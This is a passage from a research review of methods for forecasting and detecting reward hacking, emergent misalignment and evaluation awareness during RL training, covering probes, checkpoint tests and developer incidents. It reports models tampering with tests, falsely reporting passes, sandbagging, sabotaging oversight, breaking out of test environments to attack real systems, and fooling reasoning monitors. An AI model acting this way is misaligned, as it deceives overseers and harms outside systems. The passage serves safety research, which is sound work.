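|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 27 | 22 |
| Proxy recognition | 47 | 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | 103 | 96 |
| Onset of hacking | 164 | 164 |

For the direct questions, the steps given are when each component passed a threshold of 0.25. The activations moved a few steps earlier, but Beigi and colleagues calculated the directions from answers at step 200, after hacking had taken over. A developer watching a new run would have to use directions from an earlier run.

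The very early rise in correctness self-assessment doesn't show that the model could judge correctness, because the marking scheme rewards a clear and specific verdict whether or not it is right. A model that firmly calls a hack correct can get a high mark, and that seems to have happened here. At step 40, well after this component had passed its threshold, the model's reasoning still treated 82 percent of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions, compared with 14 percent by step 200.

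### What the 40 steps are worth

For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combine the components into one score. If $C_i$, $P_i$ and $E_i$ are the marks for the three answers about hack $i$ in a fixed set of $N$ hacks, the score is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,C_i \ge 4,\; P_i \ge 4,\; E_i \ge 4\,].$$

This is harder to satisfy by accident, because a high mark for exploit reasoning requires a specific account of how the solution gets past the tests. The combined score passed 0.35 near step 124, giving a lead time of about 40 steps. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report that the score still came first with nearby thresholds.

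They also checked whether the score helps predict later hacking when the current hack rate is already known. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both quantities and looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Combined score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now in between | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

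High-scoring checkpoints that hardly hacked went on to hack more, 20 steps later, than low-scoring checkpoints that already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of rollouts. Few other studies of early signals make this comparison, but it doesn't control for the training step. The score rises throughout training, so among the checkpoints that hardly hacked, those with high scores were probably also the latest in training and the closest to onset. A forecast from the step number alone might produce a similar table. The 200 checkpoints must also come from several runs, and neighboring checkpoints in one run are far from independent.

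Simpler alarms might have worked as well. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 percent. Anyone who can label hacks for the combined score already has the complete tests, and could have seen this gap open around the time the score gave its alarm. Another option is to count hacks. In the one problem that Beigi and colleagues follow through training, the model was already using a loophole at step 40. But they don't report when the overall hack rate passed 1 or 5 percent, so we can't tell how much notice a count would have given.

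### After the grader changes

Beigi and colleagues report no run that trained the same model from the start with a sound grader, which would have let them measure false alarms by checking whether the score stayed low. All their results with repaired or random rewards come from copies of one checkpoint at about step 180, when the model was already hacking in 40 percent of rollouts.

They continued training one copy with the complete tests as its reward. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73, twice the alarm threshold. A developer relying on the score would have kept getting alarms about a model that almost never hacked. The score also stayed at that level in another copy, whose grader had all three loopholes closed.

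When the original grader returned after 80 steps of honest training, hacking passed 25 percent again in only 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This suggests that the high score did reflect something real, but the remaining 3 percent of hacks may explain the speed just as well. In Prime Intellect's experiment, a planted word that started in 1.56 percent of stories reached half of them in 18 steps.

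With random rewards, the score fell back to about 0.15 within 70 steps, and 4 to 7 percent of rollouts were hack-like. Beigi and colleagues conclude that only a coherent reward preserves the knowledge. They may be right, but random rewards don't reinforce any skill, so the result doesn't show how the score would change in a run with a sound grader.

Better evidence of timing comes from copies with two of the three loopholes closed. Hacking moved to the remaining loophole, and the model's ability to explain it rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did. This held for all three loopholes, but always in a model that had already learned to hack.

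### Other models, and removing the directions

The paper claims to cover seven models in three families but names only six: four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, one Llama and one OLMo. Some of its comparisons also include base versions missing from that list, so it is unclear how the seven were counted. It gives no results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The 40-step lead comes from the 14-billion-parameter model alone, because the paper reports levels at the end of training rather than onset steps for the other models with results.

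The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finished with a combined score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8 percent. This was the closest to a run without onset, and the score correctly stayed low, although a model that small may simply be bad at answering the questions. At seven to eight billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Llama had the highest score of all, 0.82, but hacked in 48 percent of rollouts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models. A score threshold that works for one model could therefore give wrong predictions for another.

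To test whether the knowledge contributes to hacking, Beigi and colleagues removed the part of the activations along the three directions. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, more than when they removed control directions. Coding accuracy without a grader barely changed, falling from 61 to 59 percent. The model also produced fewer partly correct programs that passed the flawed tests, and more programs that simply failed. The directions thus seem to matter for satisfying the grader in general, not only for hacking.

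### A precursor tested on runs that never develop the ability

Howe shows how much the missing runs can matter. The study is a single-author preprint about small models outside reinforcement learning, but it scores a precursor more explicitly than any other work on the subject. It examines induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "A B" and a later "A", the model predicts "B". Two attention heads can do this together. An early head, called the previous-token head, marks each position with the token that came before it. A later head finds the position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. The later head relies on those marks, so the previous-token head is a natural precursor.

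Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention reached 0.10. Onset was the point at which the model predicted repeated text better by 2 nats, roughly a factor of 7.4 in the probability of the right token, in two consecutive evaluations. Alarm and onset had a rank correlation of 0.977 across the runs, the same as for the rule based on training loss. The median lead was 975 steps (about 15 percent of the time to onset), compared with 50 steps for the loss rule. The model's early progress at copying did not predict when onset came (correlation −0.03), so here an internal signal was clearly a better predictor of timing than the behavior itself.

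The forecasts were also more precise than a guess based on earlier runs. Onsets were spread over 1,750 steps. After calibration on half of the runs, the precursor gave a 300-step window for each of the other 15, and every onset fell inside its window. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it once to new runs. Onset fell in the window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs on another artificial language.

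To test for false alarms, Howe built 15 runs that could not learn induction. Ten had training data without any repetition, and five had a single layer, which is too few for the two-step mechanism. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which attention to the previous token helps with ordinary prediction, so the precursor is useful even without induction. With this language, the alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not learn induction.

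Also requiring a small improvement in copying at the same evaluation eliminated the false alarms in those ten runs. In ten runs that did learn induction, the combined alarm ranked the onsets in the correct order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms, though the underlying false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 percent.

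The trap language is directly relevant to the coding experiment. Judging whether a program is correct and predicting which tests it will pass are also useful for honest programming, so training with a sound grader should encourage both. Exploit reasoning is more specific, but it overlaps with ordinary code review, and a better programmer should be better at explaining why a bad program passes a weak test. Nobody has measured how far the combined score would rise in an honest run.

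A fixed lead of 975 steps would have failed when the training recipe changed. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between precursor and onset grew by a factor of 2.27, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. The ratio of onset step to alarm step held up better, at about 1.19, and a range of 1.11 to 1.36 covered all five onsets at a new learning rate. But predictions from this range are much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,300, the predicted onset falls between about steps 5,880 and 7,210, a window nearly as wide as the whole spread of onsets in the original 30 runs.

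In another single-author preprint, *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) reports a similar result on public models. Dong fitted a forecasting rule to previous-token attention in five models and used it to estimate when a later ability appeared in six others, with a median error of about 5 percent. Other reasonable choices of threshold and interpolation gave errors from 4.4 to 13 percent, and using randomly chosen attention heads gave 42.5 percent. Random heads are an easy baseline to beat. Predicting the typical onset in earlier models would be a harder one, since Howe found that five public models of one family all acquired induction at about the same point in training.

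Dong also suggests why behavior can stay flat while its components form. If an ability needs several components at once, a model with all but one of them has almost none of the ability. Removing a single component from a working circuit left a median of 17 percent of the ability, whereas a theory of partial credit would predict 50 to 83 percent. Components that are useful by themselves can still form early, and these are the ones a probe can find in advance, but they are also the most likely to appear in runs where the ability never develops.

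### A probe that needed no labels

In older experiments on grokking, Howe also tried to predict onset without a known precursor. One probe used only the spectrum of the network's internal representations, with no labels for the behavior. In validation, it gave warning 34,200 steps before onset, the longest lead in the study. Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on fresh runs, where it gave false alarms in networks that had learned the wrong structure and would never generalize. Within individual runs, it had mostly been detecting changes the experimenter made to the training recipe to shift the onset.

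A forecaster that combined several measurements to keep false alarms down failed in a related way. It gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on runs like those used to build it, but zero on runs with a modified recipe. The modified recipe disturbed the same features that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler probe still gave thousands of steps of warning after the change, but it was more prone to false alarms in other experiments.

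### Features linked to misalignment

Researchers have looked for internal signs of misalignment as well as reward hacking. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes makes it malicious on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here one of 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much each rose in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad examples, then added the top 1,000, one at a time, to the original model's activations to see which made it misbehave.

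The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Its rise perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones in the main comparison. It also seemed to give an early warning. In sets of 6,000 examples, the feature was already higher when 5 percent were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad examples in health advice and 75 percent in code.

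The feature rises before the behavior as the share of bad data increases, not over the course of training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each share and measured it after fine-tuning had finished. They don't report the feature at successive checkpoints, so nobody knows whether it rises before the behavior in a single run. Used as a warning sign, the feature would also have flagged code models that never showed misalignment on the test.

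Whether those alarms were false depends partly on how good the test was. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of reward hacking also scored zero for misalignment while activity in the toxic persona feature rose. Further tests found that this model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, so the feature had pointed to a real change that the main test missed. The feature can also miss misalignment. Some models fine-tuned on text written by people gave misaligned answers, many of them half incoherent, with little activity in the feature. Wang and colleagues suspect a different cause in those cases.

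Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that similar features rose after fine-tuning in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. This is good evidence that such features influence behavior, but the study again compares models only before and after training.

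Two results do concern timing. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), Arnold and Lörch found in 2025 that misaligned behavior appears well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the model's weights. Like a peak in the local learning coefficient, this peak can be recognized only afterwards, and ordinary learning can produce one too. In the coding experiment, Beigi and colleagues asked each checkpoint questions unrelated to coding and found that the combined score on these questions rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. The score and misalignment had a rank correlation of 0.87, which they acknowledge could reflect a shared upward trend. This result also lacks a comparison with honest runs.

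### Warnings within a single response

Some activation monitors give a warning on a much shorter timescale. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two versions by their activations at each token, then applied it to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data.

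Measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, the monitor had F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.96 on versions with any hacking data. A score of 1 would mean that it flagged every hack and nothing else. In Llama, the signal was highest early in the reasoning and then faded. In Qwen, it was strongest near the end, which leaves little time to intervene.

This kind of warning comes tens or hundreds of tokens before the end of an answer. It could let a developer stop the answer, but it doesn't forecast how often a later checkpoint will hack. The classifier also has to be trained on a version of the model that already hacks. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test it on successive checkpoints of a training run. If it worked there, it might count hacks with little compute, but it would still be detecting hacks rather than predicting their onset.

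### Behaviors nobody has imagined

Nearly all of these probes require someone to think of the behavior first. Beigi and colleagues wrote their questions around a flawed grader and tested them on examples of known hacks. Howe could monitor the previous-token head because researchers had already explained how induction works. Howe concedes that most worrying abilities have no known precursor.

Wang and colleagues tried to loosen this requirement by ranking features on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, so someone reading the list might have found them. But Wang and colleagues already knew the model had become misaligned, and they point out that their case was easy because the fine-tuning was brief and the behavior was simple to reproduce. A long reinforcement-learning run would change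 many more features, most of them for harmless reasons.

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built an activation direction without any examples of hacking. They had models write 1,774 short stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, and took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Over the ten turns before the model first tampered with a test, its activations moved steadily toward "going badly". They diverged from those of honest runs about five turns before the tampering. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut cheating on one task from 97 to 39 percent. Subtracting a larger amount ended the cheating, but the model then often reported that failing tests had passed.

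The direction is a weak warning sign of cheating. Seventy-three percent of the runs that never cheated reached the level at which the others cheated. A rise within the run was more informative than the level, but it ranked a cheating run above an honest one only 77 percent of the time. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction did not separate runs that cheated from runs that failed honestly. These results come from single attempts by fixed models, so they give no lead time in training steps.

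The stories contained no hacking, but Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues still had to guess that failure leads to cheating, which doesn't always hold. In a business task where the model could copy a competitor's work, most of the Gemma runs that cheated did so after at most one rejection, and activation along the direction did not rise beforehand.

A model may also hack before it has the knowledge that a probe is meant to detect. In the problem that Beigi and colleagues followed, the model used the loophole at step 40 while believing that its answer was correct. At step 80 it was unsure, and by step 140 it acknowledged in its reasoning that the program failed the task but would pass anyway. If a hack starts by accident and earns reward, the hacking could lead to exploit reasoning, and a probe would detect that reasoning too late to predict the first cases.

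## Testing each checkpoint for the behavior itself

A developer can test for the behavior directly instead of looking for a precursor. At intervals during the run, the developer puts the current checkpoint through a fixed set of situations and counts how often it hacks, lies or does anything else on a list of worrying behaviors. This is a propensity evaluation, which measures how often a model does something rather than whether it can. The developer can use the results for the simple alarm described earlier, which goes off when the behavior's rate passes a low threshold. The amount of warning depends on the number of samples, how often the tests are run, how quickly the behavior becomes more common, and whether the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test.

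### Samples and spacing

As noted earlier, 1,000 samples without a case still leave rates up to about 0.3 percent possible. For a sample of $n$, the limit is the rate at which the sample would be empty 5 percent of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A limit of 0.3 percent would be reassuring if rates changed slowly. But at a growth constant of 0.224 per step, the value from Prime Intellect's planted word "forgotten", a behavior goes from 0.1 to 50 percent in

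$$\frac{\ln 999}{0.224} \approx 31$$

steps. A developer who tests every 50 steps could find nothing at one checkpoint and hacks in most samples at the next.

Suppose the developer can draw an average of 20 samples per training step and wants to see at least one case ten or more steps before the behavior reaches 50 percent. At this growth rate, the chance of success depends heavily on how the developer divides up the samples. The figures below are averages over all the points between two tests where onset could fall.

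| Schedule | Chance of seeing a case in time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 samples every 50 steps | 47% |
| 200 samples every 10 steps | 99% |
| 20 samples every step | over 99.9% |

All three schedules find about nine cases in time on average. With tests 50 steps apart, however, a test that happens to fall late in the rise finds many cases at once, and otherwise usually none are found in time. Spacing hardly matters when growth is slow. If the odds double every 20 steps, as in the hypothetical run at the start, all three schedules succeed almost every time.

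Frequent small tests are worse than infrequent large ones at showing whether a rate is growing. To distinguish a rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.2 percent by two standard errors, a developer needs about 12,000 samples at each of the two checkpoints. A single case is also weak evidence of growth. If a behavior stays at one in 100,000 samples throughout a run of 2,000 steps, a developer who tests 20 samples at each step has a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one case during the run. A sensible compromise is to test small samples often, save every tested checkpoint, and draw a much larger sample from a checkpoint as soon as a case appears.

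Testing for more behaviors also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 1 percent false alarm rate, a developer who runs 20 tests at each of 40 checkpoints should expect eight false alarms in a run where none of the behaviors appears.

When the behavior occurs in the training tasks, the training rollouts already provide hundreds of samples per step. Separate tests are more useful for behavior that the training tasks give the model no opportunity to show, such as sabotaging a monitor. These tests are often harder to repeat, because a realistic one may take an agent hours. If the behavior doesn't appear in thirty attempts, its rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent. At the growth rate above, it would then reach 50 percent in only ten steps.

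### Hacking and wider misalignment

A test for one behavior might also forecast another. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models that learned to hack the company's coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Whichever appears first, hacking or wider misalignment, could serve as an early signal of the other.

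Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public, so for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems whose tests had three loopholes. The models learned about the loopholes beforehand, either from a prompt that described them and asked the model not to use them, or from fine-tuning on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

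They began with the six misalignment tests from the original study, including one on disrupting a monitor and one on framing a colleague. Two turned out to be unsuitable for open models. One of these required deciphering a simple code, which most of the models could not do.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the documents alone did not make their model more misaligned, so a misalignment test before reinforcement learning would have given no warning. Results for the open models were less consistent.

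| Model | Misalignment rose after the documents | Learned to hack during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | no | yes |
| Olmo 32B | yes | yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | no | no |
| GPT-OSS-120B | yes | no |

Early misalignment was followed by hacking in one model but not in another, and a third model hacked without showing it first. Guessing would produce similar results, though four models are too few to prove that the signal is useless. Knowledge of the loopholes predicted hacking no better. After reading the documents, the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25 to 30 percent of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent before. Yet neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack unless the prompt also described the loopholes.

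Hacking was also an unreliable predictor of misalignment. In the four Olmo runs with documents alone, the average misalignment score ended between 5.7 and 12.8 percent. The highest average came mostly from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time. It scored no more than 5.5 percent on any other reported test. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, all four models learned to hack, but the misalignment score of GPT-OSS-120B fell significantly.

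Golechha and colleagues scored every checkpoint in only one run. They plot its hacking and misalignment rates together but don't report which rose first. In the other runs, they tested a hand-picked checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so those runs can't show whether misalignment appeared earlier.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that penalizing hacks, using a monitor that reliably identified them, reduced the wider misalignment. This is good evidence that hacking contributes to misalignment, but it doesn't show that a test for hacking would give advance warning. The same training updates could increase both, so that they appear at the same time.

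Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later, more extreme version of the experiment, in which researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The model did nothing as severe before this training. Here too, the comparison is between a starting model and a trained one, so it gives no lead time.

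The open reproduction is more informative about false alarms because it includes control runs, which many other experiments lack. These runs used the same training with the loopholes removed. Olmo 7B still became slightly more misaligned in them, so an alarm triggered by any increase would have gone off without any hacking. Some of the original scoring rules would have caused more false alarms because they counted evasive or empty answers as misaligned and garbled text as strategic reasoning. Reinforcement learning can garble a model's text, so a misalignment score could rise during a run just because the writing got worse. Golechha and colleagues replaced these rules with a stricter one.

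They also found two ways a clean result could mislead. In several runs with a penalty on drifting from the starting model, the model hacked while its written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. A test that relied on this reasoning would have missed the hacks. In some long runs, reward collapsed to nearly zero after the model learned to hack. The model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before, so a few clean checkpoints are no reason to stop testing.

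### When the model recognizes the test

All these counts are reliable only if a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it behave differently, and this awareness can increase during the run that the developer is trying to monitor.

The clearest example comes from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined checkpoints from a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2 percent at the start of this stretch to 20.6 percent at the end, although the training included no alignment tasks. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

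Let $a$ be the share of samples in which the model recognizes the test, $r$ its rate of misbehavior when it doesn't, and $r'$ its rate when it does. The test measures

$$m = (1-a)\,r + a\,r'.$$

Suppose the model misbehaves 30 percent of the time when it doesn't recognize a test and never when it does. If the share of tests it recognizes grows from 2 to 20.6 percent, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 29.4 to 23.8 percent, although the model's behavior hasn't changed in the situations the developer cares about. If the rate when it doesn't recognize a test rose to 36 percent over the same period, the measured rate would still fall, to 28.6 percent.

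One correction is to discard the samples in which the model mentions the test, but this misses any in which the model recognizes the test without mentioning it. In the example below, the model mentions the test in half of the cases in which it recognizes one.

| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate, when the model does not recognize the test | 30% | 36% |
| Samples in which it recognizes the test | 4% | 41.2% |
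| Samples in which it mentions the test | 2% | 20.6% |
| Measured rate, all samples | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| Measured rate without the samples that mention the test | 29.4% | 26.7% |

The corrected rate still falls while the real rate rises. Discarding samples can also bias the estimate, since the situations that look most like tests may also be the ones that most encourage the behavior.

In the o3 run, rising awareness did not clearly hide misbehavior. On one test, where the model could give a safety board false answers about its wish for power, the rate of misbehavior fluctuated without a significant net change. On many other tests it stayed high or rose. A more suspicious change came between the end of this stretch and the released model. On a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, misbehavior dropped from 95.2 to 0.7 percent, while reasoning about oversight or grading, which Schoen and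 Nitishinskaya call metagaming, dropped from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. They can't yet tell whether the model acquired better reasons for behaving well or merely stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight and grading.

Awareness can also raise a measured rate. In another test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Between the same two points in training, metagaming in this test rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent of samples, and misbehavior rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. Because awareness can shift the rate in either direction, no fixed correction could work for both tests.

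Metagaming would have given a false alarm in the o3 run if used as an early signal of reward hacking, unless the hacking came later. It rose over the run on both alignment and capability tests. In at least one test, it rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise there. But successful reward hacking remained very rare in all the training environments over the same period.

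The behavior was also hard to count because the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, and "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for almost anything related to tests. Someone had to read many samples to notice these meanings, and a keyword search fixed at the start of the run would have missed them.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts that Schoen and colleagues changed how often models acted covertly by inserting or removing reasoning about being in a test. Knecht and colleagues tried similar changes in open reasoning models and found small effects at most. Other work the paper cites suggests that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them behave more safely on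 tests, even if they never mention a test. Golechha and colleagues found a hint of this in their own models, where telling a hacking model that it was in an evaluation reduced its measured misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. They tested only two models this way and are not confident in the effect.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to judge the alignment of one developer's frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

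One remedy is to change the model's internal activations so that it treats the test as real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites experiments in which this weakened test-specific behavior and made outputs more like those in deployment. But awareness of being tested may have several separate parts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring it in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. The measures formed three loosely related groups, covering what the model does, what its activations represent, and how it responds to safety-related wording. Suppressing one of these could leave the others intact. The paper recommends rewriting tests to resemble ordinary use, varying their templates, and adding controls in which no effect should appear.

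Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, don't try to hide the test. They measure how far a model's behavior depends on what it expects a grader to reward. They fine-tune two copies of a checkpoint on synthetic documents that make opposite claims. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style $f$ while the developer $D$ prefers the opposite style, $\neg f$. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

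$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $G$ stands for the grader. If the first copy uses style $f$ in 70 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 40 points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the developer has a negative gap.

Across checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 run, the gap trended upward, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed comparatively flat. The documents' claims about grading also had far more effect on whether late checkpoints kept their promises or falsified reports than on whether early ones did. A late checkpoint may therefore score high on honesty only because it predicts that graders will reward honesty.

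As a check, Højmark and colleagues measured two models that other researchers had trained to hack. In GPT-OSS-120B, the gap for one coding style was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the hacking version. The gap changed far less in Kimi K2.5, which had learned to hack less thoroughly. The measure evidently responds to hacking, but these comparisons give no lead time because they cover only the models before and after training. The results for the o3 checkpoints give none either, because they don't include an onset of hacking. Each measurement also takes two rounds of fine-tuning per checkpoint, which is far too much work to repeat at every step.

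### What developers caught during training

Anthropic has published the most detail about what its tests caught and missed. It did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training. The next generation, Claude 4, was the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Among other problems, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas.

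Anthropic later investigated the cause by running a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model. The rate of this misbehavior fell only slightly and levelled off early. A small run like this could have shown in advance that more of the same training wouldn't solve the problem, but Anthropic did it only afterwards.

Early detection was more successful in February 2026, during the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments that had taught them. This was detection rather than a forecast, but early detection is still useful because the amount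 of training a developer has to discard grows with the delay between onset and discovery. Anthropic doesn't report how often the behavior occurred, or whether it was found through a scheduled checkpoint test or by someone reading outputs.

By that spring, Anthropic was creating new training environments faster than its systems could check them. Its automated reviews flagged suspicious environments before and during training, but a person had to decide each case, and new hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the filters could catch them. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because reviewers had dismissed correct alarms as false. A lower alarm threshold would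 not have helped with those, and the extra alarms might have made reviewers more dismissive.

A more serious failure of the tests involved a series of cybersecurity exercises. Several Claude models were supposed to find a hidden piece of information inside a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic later wrote in its alignment assessment of these incidents that audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

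More samples of the existing tests would probably not have changed that. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents across six runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Yet when Anthropic simulated the essentials of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Five attempts in that situation would almost certainly have revealed the problem, but no earlier test had combined mixed evidence about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added such tests. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, take harmful actions in about 30 percent of attempts.

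Tracking checkpoints might not have helped either. One of the faults Anthropic identified was biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real. The company found examples in transcripts from reinforcement learning, but their rate did not rise over training. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

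The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had begun its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found an incident from January that had gone unnoticed until August.

OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI said publicly that tests run after the attack indicated that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). This claim is about blocking harmful actions, so it doesn't show whether any earlier test had suggested that the model would attempt them.

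In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The statement mentions no checkpoint test that gave warning of the July attack, but acknowledges that OpenAI had not been monitoring all training and use of models with tools. OpenAI's new monitoring system is a way to stop harmful actions quickly, not to forecast how a later checkpoint will behave. It examines the model's activations at every token and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after something suspicious surfaces, and uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it monitors.

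OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. The idea is similar to SimHack's, except that developers would judge the small runs directly instead of fitting a simulator to them. The large run restarted on August 28, after OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The August statement doesn't specify which behaviors the small runs tested, how many samples they used, or what result would have kept the large run on hold, so nobody outside the company can check whether the small runs predicted anything about the large one.

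OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its system card describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. This evaluation can stop a bad model from leaving training. But if a behavior appears partway through a run, the developer learns of it only at the evaluation, after having used compute on every training step since onset.
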